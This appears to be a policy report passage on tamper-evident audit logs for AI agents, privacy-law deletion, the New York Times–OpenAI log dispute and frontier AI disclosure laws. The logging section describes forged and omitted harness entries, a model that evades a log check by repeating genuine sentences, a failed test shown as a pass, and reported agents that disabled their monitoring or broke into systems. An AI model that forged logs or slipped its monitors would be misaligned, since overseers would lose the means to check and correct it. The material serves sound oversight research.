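Forward-secure keys are a good defence against a hacker or an AI agent that breaks into the logging computer. They are little use to a regulator who suspects the company, since the company could keep a copy of A(0) from the start. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the first entry. That assumption is much closer to a regulator's position, so anchoring matters more than secret keys for a legal duty to keep logs. Schneier and Kelsey also suggested a simple form of anchoring, in which separate computers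 regularly record the heads of each other's logs, so that someone who rewrites one log has to alter the others too.

### What tamper evidence costs

Making an AI agent's log show tampering adds little processing time. Besides *AuditWeave* and *Agent Flight Recorder*, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which proposes security controls for agents, reports how long its cryptography takes. The table gives times in microseconds (millionths of a second).

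| Prototype | Ordinary logging, per event | Tamper-evident logging, per event |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | 0.24 | 22.42 |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 20.3 | 47.6 |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Not reported | Under 15 for the hash chain, plus about 102 for a signature |

*AuditWeave* takes 93 times as long as ordinary logging, but it should slow an agent very little because an agent spends most of its time waiting for other things. According to *Authenticated Workflows*, a request to a model or a remote service takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. *AuditWeave*'s 48 microseconds is about a tenth of 1% of the shortest such wait.

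Storage grows more noticeably. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the average entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes, mostly because the tamper-evident version also recorded more detail about each action, such as who had approved it. At that size, 100,000 actions take up about 51 megabytes. Checking is also quick. In *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026), verifying the record of one agent run took 0.47 milliseconds, compared with almost 17 seconds to repeat the run.

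The developers of these prototypes took the measurements themselves, often on artificial workloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed the records of five real coding tasks, and the added time was again tiny, about 14 microseconds per action, but the records contained only 38 actions in total.

Logs that cover everything a computer's operating system does, including every file it opens, require far more processing. They are useful for checking on an agent because they do not rely on the agent's own software. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues found that QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the work it was recording. Under heavy load, the systems they compared with Nitro lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. Nitro lost almost none, and performed 10 to 25 times better in the stress tests. Lost entries are a more serious problem than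 the delay caused by extra processing, because an entry that the software drops before hashing leaves no gap in the chain.

### False and missing entries

Hash chains, Merkle trees and anchors show that nobody has changed the entries since the software recorded them. The entries may still have been false when recorded, and others may be missing.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Hearsay*. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that passes the model's requests to other programs and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness keep a false record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

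Logs can also omit events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one request per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, requests were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues noticed only because they had kept a separate record.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for such a record. The best of three AI models identified 49% of the logs that the researchers had altered and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. The readers were much better at working out what had gone wrong in a task, so a log can be useful for diagnosis even when nobody can tell whether it is complete.

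Yue Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that cryptography cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The agent may have sent only two emails, both with approval, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The agent's log is identical in both cases, including its hashes, signatures and anchors. Any test that uses only this log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so a test that accepts the claim in the first case will wrongly accept it in the second.

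The proof depends on the agent being able to leave things out, and it no longer applies once someone else keeps a record of the same emails. In Zhao's worked example, the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The fourth has no matching approval. The comparison does not show who sent it, because the gateway recorded only the account, which a person may also have been using. The gateway would also have to record which program sent each email.

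Approvals raise a similar problem. Another email in the example has an entry from the agent's own chat interface recording a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If the agent's software can write the confirmation by itself, the entry is weak evidence that a person agreed. Even if someone did agree, no log can show whether they understood what they were approving.

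A single unapproved email would disprove the company's claim that every email was approved, provided the permission server's records are complete. Proving the claim is harder because the company needs an independent record that would have caught any unapproved email. Companies that advertise "tamper-proof logs" have usually addressed only changes made to entries after they are recorded.

### A record outside the agent's control

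A log should therefore be written by something outside the system whose actions it records. A design flaw can cause a harness to omit events, and a capable agent may be able to edit or switch off a log on a computer it controls. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its internally deployed agents had interfered with systems meant to monitor them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

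Few agents have such a record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, using an AI model to read the source code and another company's model to check its verdicts. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework. Three kept append-only logs, but they wrote those logs themselves.

To test a remedy, the researchers placed a recorder at two points that a harness cannot avoid: its exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. They compared this outside record with the harness's own. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside record, and had invented or altered anything that appeared only in its own. The comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check.

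They also set the comparison rules in advance and tested it on 84 new runs with a different company's model. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and reported no inventions in the 84 genuine records. An AI model that knew the rules then tried to add false entries without being detected. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded. A one-line correction blocked this method but caused a few false alarms.

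Both recording points were necessary. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of the model's exchanges contained the same false result as the harness's log. The record of the computer's actions revealed the change because it included the test program's failure code. This worked in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. However, the experiments were small, with five harnesses and tasks of no more than seven minutes. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for agents that run for days.

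The agent must also be unable to bypass the recorder. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues cut off every network connection except one that passed through the recorder, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded. This is much harder on an ordinary company network, and Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their own recorder would miss any action that bypassed it. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but have not built this.

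The recorder must be outside the control of whomever the investigator distrusts. A hospital that wants to know what its agent did can rely on a mail gateway run by its own IT department, but a regulator investigating the hospital cannot, because that department answers to the hospital's managers. The company that supplies the model may be a better source. It often keeps its own copy of every exchange, and in the 84 runs the supplier's copies of all 708 exchanges matched the outside record exactly.

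A frontier developer that uses its own model internally runs the model, the harness and the computers, so it writes every record of what the model did. If it sent signed heads to a regulator, it could not secretly rewrite those records later, but it could still leave events out from the start. To detect such omissions, an outside organisation would have to run one of the recorders itself.

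## Logs, privacy law and evidence in court

An audit log often contains personal data, such as the names of people the system dealt with, what they typed, and which employees approved or overrode its decisions. European privacy law limits how long a company may keep such data, which is difficult to delete from a log that nobody can alter. A court can order a company to keep its logs longer than planned, or to hand them over.

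### When a company has to delete log entries

Under the *storage limitation* principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must erase or anonymize personal data once it no longer needs the data for their original purpose and any retention period set by law has ended. The GDPR also gives people a *right to erasure*. *Right of deletion*, a notice from Spain's tax authority (Agencia Tributaria), lists several grounds for using this right, including that the data are no longer necessary or that the person has withdrawn consent.

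*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, guidance from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions to this right, including for data that a company needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, a hospital could refuse to delete a patient's entries from a high-risk system's log after three months, because the Act requires it to keep them for at least six. After eight months, it would need another reason, such as a lawsuit over the patient's treatment.

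The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to delete personal data from a blockchain, where records are hard to change. Under its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a company that did not plan for deletion may have to delete the whole blockchain. The company also cannot assume that the life of the blockchain is a suitable retention period for everything in it. The guidelines became final in July 2026, with very few changes from the previous year's draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

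Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a ledger that one company runs for itself, and most AI audit logs are of this kind. But the EDPB expects such a company to consider whether it needs an unalterable ledger, and suggests that the same safeguards may be useful. The company also has a weaker justification for keeping personal data, since it does not have to persuade anyone else to delete their copies.

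Correcting a mistake in a log is often easier than deleting it. The EDPB accepts that a company can sometimes correct a mistake by adding a later entry that cancels the wrong one, leaving the original in place.

### Three ways to delete from a permanent log

**Keeping only hashes.** A company can store the log entries in an ordinary database and put only their hashes in the permanent record. With the simple hash chain described earlier, an auditor cannot recalculate the values across a deleted entry. The company can solve this by hashing each entry separately and then chaining the results:

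c(i) = H(salt i, entry i)

h(i) = H(h(i−1), c(i))

The *salt* is a long random number, different for each entry. To delete entry 400, the company erases the entry and its salt but keeps c(400), so the rest of the chain still passes every check.

The salt prevents guessing. Without it, if an entry consisted only of a six-digit patient number, someone could hash all million possibilities in seconds to find the match. The EDPB still counts a salted hash as personal data while the salt exists. Once the company deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, provided the salt has not leaked and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB also describes *commitments*, which serve the same purpose. The best of these reveal nothing about the original data once the company has deleted the data and the secret value needed to check it.

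The main weakness is that c(400) proves an entry existed but not what it contained. A hospital that wanted to hide its agent's deletion command could erase the entry and claim that a patient had requested the erasure. A good log would therefore record who approved each erasure and why. It would also hash personal details separately from technical ones, so that the hospital could erase a patient's name but keep the command and the time.

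**Destroying the key.** A company can instead encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the entries. The encrypted text stays in the log, but nobody can read it. This is useful for write-once storage and old backups, where the company cannot remove the entries themselves.

Erasing personal data by destroying its encryption key works only if the company destroys every copy of the key, which is hard to prove to an outsider. The EDPB also warns that all encryption has a limited life and that future quantum computers may break it. The encrypted contents would then become readable again, whereas a hash does not contain the entry. Destroying one person's key can also affect entries about other people. If an agent sends an email from a doctor to a patient, destroying the patient's key may also erase the doctor's record of it.

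The EDPB advises against putting personal data on a blockchain as plain, encrypted or hashed text. If a company has to put something there, the EDPB prefers a commitment or a keyed hash that only proves the data existed, with the data itself stored elsewhere.

A company can also divide its log by date and type of data, with a separate retention period for each part. It might close each month's log separately, send the head to an outsider, and delete the personal entries when their retention period ends. It could keep measurements of the system's error rate for years, since they name nobody. This is the simplest method and probably the best starting point for most companies. But someone has to sort the data correctly, which is difficult with chatbot conversations because people can mention anything in them. The company also has to stop its routine deletions when a lawsuit begins.

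### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had used millions of its articles without permission to build their AI models. Other publishers have since joined the case. The publishers want ChatGPT's conversation logs because these could show how often it repeated their articles or used them to answer questions.

OpenAI was routinely deleting some of those conversations. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that it invaded the privacy of people who "have nothing to do with the lawsuit" (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*).

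In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to change the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Others would have deleted chats for unrelated reasons, such as having asked about their health. The continuing duty lasted almost five months. In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end it, with some exceptions (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

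The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, according to the text on activeMind.legal, so an American order like this one does not qualify. A company with European users would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead.

The two sides also disagreed about how many logs OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In a later court filing, the publishers suing OpenAI say they asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers.

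OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample and offered instead to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. He also rejected the privacy objection. OpenAI says it removed or masked personal details and restricted what the publishers could copy and print.

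OpenAI had already delivered a version in December 2025. According to the News Plaintiffs, it contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version on 22 January.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs predated a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. The order, quoted on the AI copyright website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy. Wang also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee who testified on its behalf.

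In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because it kept deleting logs after Wang's order. OpenAI had repeatedly told the court that it could not readily search its logs for the publishers' articles, but the publishers say its own witness later contradicted this.

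These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the filing has much of the witness's testimony blacked out. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately comment. On its website, OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as proved that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. That request appears to be undecided. The main case is at *summary judgment*, the stage at which a judge can decide claims without a trial, and the publishers were still awaiting a ruling in November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Stein gave the publishers until 25 November to pursue their claims about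 ChatGPT's answers at this stage, and OpenAI until 11 December to respond.

No AI law required OpenAI to keep these conversations, yet they have become central evidence against it. Tamper-evident storage could have shown which logs OpenAI removed, but it could not have made the compressed logs searchable or the redacted ones readable.

### What happens when a company withholds evidence in Europe

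The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, will soon make it riskier to withhold logs. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and EU countries must apply it through their national laws. It counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

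The directive covers death, injury (such as from a faulty medical device), medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes some property and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant wrongly refused by a bank's credit-scoring system could not use it.

Under Article 9, an injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a company may also have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. A European court could therefore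 ask for a usable summary of the relevant logs, where that is proportionate, so that the injured person doesn't have to search millions of entries.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The injured person still has to prove the damage and that the defect caused it, but the court presumes the cause too if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. The defendant can try to disprove either presumption.

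If an AI-controlled insulin pump gave a patient a dangerous dose at home, a log of the glucose readings, the dose and any manual changes might let the manufacturer show that the pump worked correctly and the patient entered the wrong number. If the manufacturer kept the log but refused to disclose it, the court would presume a defect. The court would find a tamper-evident log with an outside anchor more convincing than an ordinary file.

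### Whether the directive rewards keeping fewer logs

A manufacturer might conclude that it is safer to record very little. Logs can help the opposing party in court, as OpenAI has found. Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that has no log is not withholding one.

The directive partly addresses this worry. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred. The European Union's example is a product that lacks legally required logging functions. A court must also presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, if the injured person would find this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be correct. An AI system's complexity can be enough to make proof that difficult. A manufacturer without logs would then have trouble rebutting the presumption.

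These protections leave gaps. The AI Act's logging rules for AI in regulated products start about 20 months after the directive applies. Even then, a company can meet the Act's broad requirements with a fairly sparse log. If the pump shows no obvious fault, the patient may have no other evidence that a defect was likely. A manufacturer could therefore still benefit in some cases from recording little, especially where no law requires a log.

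Another gap arises when someone other than the defendant holds the log. The directive makes manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers liable, but generally not a hospital that only uses the product. If the hospital keeps the logs on its own servers, they may not be at the manufacturer's disposal. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Logs may also be deleted long before a claim is brought. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and claims can generally start up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A manufacturer that keeps logs for only six months may have nothing left to disclose, and if it deleted them on schedule before anyone complained, it probably has not broken the disclosure rule. Keeping every patient's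 data for ten years in case one of them sues would be hard to reconcile with storage limitation. The manufacturer could instead keep technical records without names for the full period, and keep complete entries only where there was a fault, an injury or a complaint.

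## What a catastrophic risk report must contain and when it is due

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois make developers describe dangers before harm occurs, in three documents. A *frontier AI framework* is a standing policy for all of a developer's frontier models. A *transparency report* covers one model, and the developer publishes it when releasing that model. An *internal-use summary* is a confidential account, sent to a state agency, of the risks from models that the developer is using itself.

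Most of the wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois act both follow it closely.

| | Frontier AI framework | Transparency report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Large frontier developers |
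| What it covers | All the developer's frontier models | One new or substantially modified model | Risks from the developer's own use of its models |
| When it is due | Always in place; yearly review; changes public within 30 days | Before release or at the same time | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | A state agency |
| Redactions | Yes, on listed grounds | Yes, on listed grounds | No rule, but the document is confidential |

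### Frontier AI frameworks

A large frontier developer has to write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer:

- incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
- sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests whether a model has reached them;
- applies safeguards in response to those tests;
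- reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
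- governs itself internally so that all of this happens;
- manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems for overseeing it.

The law lists the topics a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. One company could comply by setting its threshold for biological risk at a model that can guide a student through making a known pathogen, while another could wait until a model can design a new one. Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) similarly calls the item on outside assessors a "self-described policy commitment", because the developer only has to describe what it does.

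Since a developer must follow its own framework, a vague one is legally safer for it than a precise one. A company that promises to consider suitable safeguards can hardly break that promise. New York leaves a little less room for vagueness, because it requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask only how the developer "approaches" it. New York is also putting the law under a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules. The act suggests that one of these rules might require developers to send the office their frameworks. In California and Illinois, a developer only has to put the framework on its website.

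The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. No deadline is tied to a particular model. Read literally, these rules would let a company relax a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish the change on 1 July. An attorney general could argue that the version on the website still applied on 2 June, but the statutes do not settle which reading is correct.

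### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Almost none of these items concern danger, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million could comply without mentioning any harm its model might help someone cause.

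Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments under their framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else they did to follow the framework for that model. Because the law requires only summaries, readers learn what the company concluded but may not see the tests. Illinois calls for these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would help researchers compare many reports but would not add to what each one discloses.

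A developer doesn't have to write a separate document. Many companies already publish a *system card* or *model card*, a technical description of a new model, and this is enough if it contains the required items.

The statutes call release "deployment" and define it fairly broadly, as letting any outsider use, copy or change the model, or build it into other software. Access for a single bank would count, but giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing would not. Illinois also exempts access that is mainly for research.

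A "substantially modified" version of an existing model also needs a new report, but none of the statutes defines how large the modification has to be. Large developers write their own test and must explain it in their framework. This gives a lot of discretion to a company that updates its models many times a year, although anyone can read the test and complain if the company ignores it. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, so they don't have to publish a test.

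### Internal-use summaries

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks from using its frontier models in-house. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, in New York to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

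The statutes do not list what the summary must contain, so a single page might be enough. The word "any" covers every assessment the developer makes, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to make one. That requirement comes indirectly from the framework, because the developer must describe there how it assesses the risks of internal use and must then follow what it wrote.

In California, a developer can replace the default three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. In New York, the office must agree to the new schedule. In the Illinois provision, the developer "specifies" the schedule, but the closing phrase "agreed upon by the Agency" could apply to the schedule or only to written updates. Two law firms, Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster (in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), interpret it as requiring the agency to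 agree to the schedule.

All three states exempt these summaries from public records laws and tell their agencies to limit which staff can read them. The California legislature reasoned that making the information public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York's office may pass a summary to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the attorney general. The matching clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not internal-use summaries.

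### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

Some redactions are clearly sensible, such as removing test details that show exactly how a model helped someone make a pathogen more infectious. Claims of trade secrecy are harder to judge from outside, and no official has to approve a redaction before the document is published. The redaction rules cover only published documents, so they do not authorise a developer to black out parts of an internal-use summary, but the developer writes that summary and can leave things out of it.

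All three laws prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also must not mislead about whether they are following their framework. These bans are not limited to the required documents, so they appear to also cover an executive's interview or a company blog post.

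A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company ran competent tests, announced that its model could not help build a weapon, and turned out to be wrong, the exemption would probably protect it. An executive who sincerely said the same thing without reading the company's test results would have a weaker defence, because the statement must also be reasonable.

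The bans apply to statements, so a company that says nothing about a danger does not breach them unless its silence makes its other statements misleading. The penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lied about its model would break the law but would not face a civil penalty under it, although other laws, such as those on fraud, might apply.

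### Which Illinois duties start in 2027 and which in 2028

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only two of its duties have a later date, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. Summaries of the act can give the impression that almost everything starts in 2028. Latham & Watkins' comparison chart, for instance, lists "disclosure" under 2027 and "framework/audit" under 2028.

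| From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Frontier AI framework |
| Internal-use summaries | Yearly independent audit (or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, if later) |
| Ban on false statements, and redaction rules | |
| Incident reports, disclosure statements and whistleblower protections | |

In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. A developer without one might argue that it has nothing to summarise. This should rarely happen, because the thresholds are the same in all three states and a company that already has a framework for California or New York can summarise the assessments it made under that. Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes for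 Illinois.

### The European duties and the code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These are the most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause serious, widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

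Article 55 is binding but short, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that don't sign may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is not a complete defence, because by its own terms the code is a guide and not conclusive evidence of compliance. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

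Like the American laws, the code distinguishes between a standing framework and a report on one model, but its framework is more demanding. For most systemic risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days after the framework is completed.

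One document can serve both the EU and California. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is written for an imaginary developer and draws on both the code and SB 53.

The code also requires a signatory to determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before it continues to develop, release or use the model. The signatory makes this judgement itself, using criteria it wrote. If the risks are not acceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. The state laws, by contrast, allow a release whatever the assessment found, unless the developer's own framework prohibits it.

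### What a Model Report has to argue and show

The core of a signatory's Model Report is a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model or safeguards that fail. The signatory must also state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if its case depended on the model being unable to operate a laboratory robot, it would have to say so and revise the report if that changed. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

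The evidence has to include:

- every evaluation result relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests and, where possible, how the model compared with people;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
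- the safeguards, and their known limitations;
- reports from external evaluators, where available, or the reasons for not using any;
- a broad outline of how the developer plans to change the model over the next six months.

The random samples are especially useful. A company might report that its model failed 90% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability. With the samples, an official could see that the model failed because the test software kept crashing. A summary under the state laws would normally include only the 90% figure.

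The report must also describe how people have used the model so far, including to develop, supervise or test other models. It must mention changes that affect the wider risks from AI, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

The AI Office must have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer cannot redact this copy unless a national security law requires it to. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its justification for going ahead and any changes to the wider risks.

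A developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's justification. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model meets the code's test for being as safe as one already assessed.

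Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. Journalists, academics and rival companies can scrutinize a Californian transparency report, but it may contain little detail. The European report contains far more, and its quality will depend largely on how many people at the AI Office have the time and skill to challenge it.

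Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers if those are not enough.

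### A timeline for one model

A hypothetical company, already a large frontier developer, operates in all three states and has signed the code. It starts training a new model on 3 May 2027, begins using it internally on 15 December, and releases it in America and Europe on 15 March 2028. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

| Date | State laws | EU Act and code |
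|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027: training starts | Framework already public under California and New York law; no report on the new model | Company notifies the Commission that it is developing one of the most advanced models |
| 31 May 2027 | Nothing due | Framework must be complete, four weeks after the notice |
| June to December 2027 | Nothing due on the new model before the company uses it | Lighter tests at points set in the framework |
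| 15 December 2027: internal use starts | Company reviews the risks as its framework describes; nothing public | Company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| 31 December 2027 | Internal-use summary to each state | Nothing due |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties begin | Nothing due |
| 15 March 2028: release | Transparency report must be online | Model Report must be with the AI Office |
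| 31 March 2028 | Next internal-use summary | Nothing due |
| 5 April 2028 | Nothing due | Last day for the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one |
| 15 September 2028 | Nothing due | Six-month update, unless an exception applies |

The public might not know for ten months that the model exists. The states could first hear of it on 31 December, 16 days after the company's staff began to use it, if the company had finished an assessment by then. If a new assessment in January found that the model was hiding its mistakes from the people supervising it, the regular summary of that finding would not be due until 31 March, 16 days after the release. The company would have to report the finding much sooner if it met the statute's fairly strict definition of a critical safety incident.

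### Disclosure without approval

Under the frontier AI laws, no state official has to read a developer's transparency report before the model is released, and none could refuse permission because of what the report contained. The developer in the timeline could publish its report at nine in the morning on 15 March and release the model a minute later. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require do not change this, because they do not cover safety. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it.

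The European system does not require approval either. Developers can submit the Model Report on the day of release, so millions of people may be using the model before the AI Office has read any of the report. The Office can order a recall later, which is a serious power when the model runs on the developer's own servers but much less useful once people have downloaded the weights.

Federal policy has moved slightly closer to review before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review process for new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

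An approval system would give officials time to spot a bad argument before anyone acted on it. But it would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and it would need reliable tests and expert staff, whose shortage already makes licensing hard to apply to AI. The state laws avoid these problems, but they let the company that profits from a release decide whether to go ahead with it.

### Risks before release

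A duty triggered by release comes too late for some of the worst dangers. Thieves can steal a model before its release. A model running as an agent inside the company can evade its controls or attack other computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Companies also use unreleased models to build the next ones, so a flaw could carry over before outsiders have seen either model. In the timeline, the company's staff use the model for three months before the main public document is due. A company that never released a model would never have to publish a transparency report on it.

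The state laws address this mainly through the internal-use summaries, which have some value. They apply whether or not the developer plans a release. They put the company's assessment on file with the state, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody had seen the danger. A misleading summary would also breach the ban on false statements. The framework supports the summaries because it must cover both the decision to use a model extensively in-house and the chance that the model will get around its overseers.

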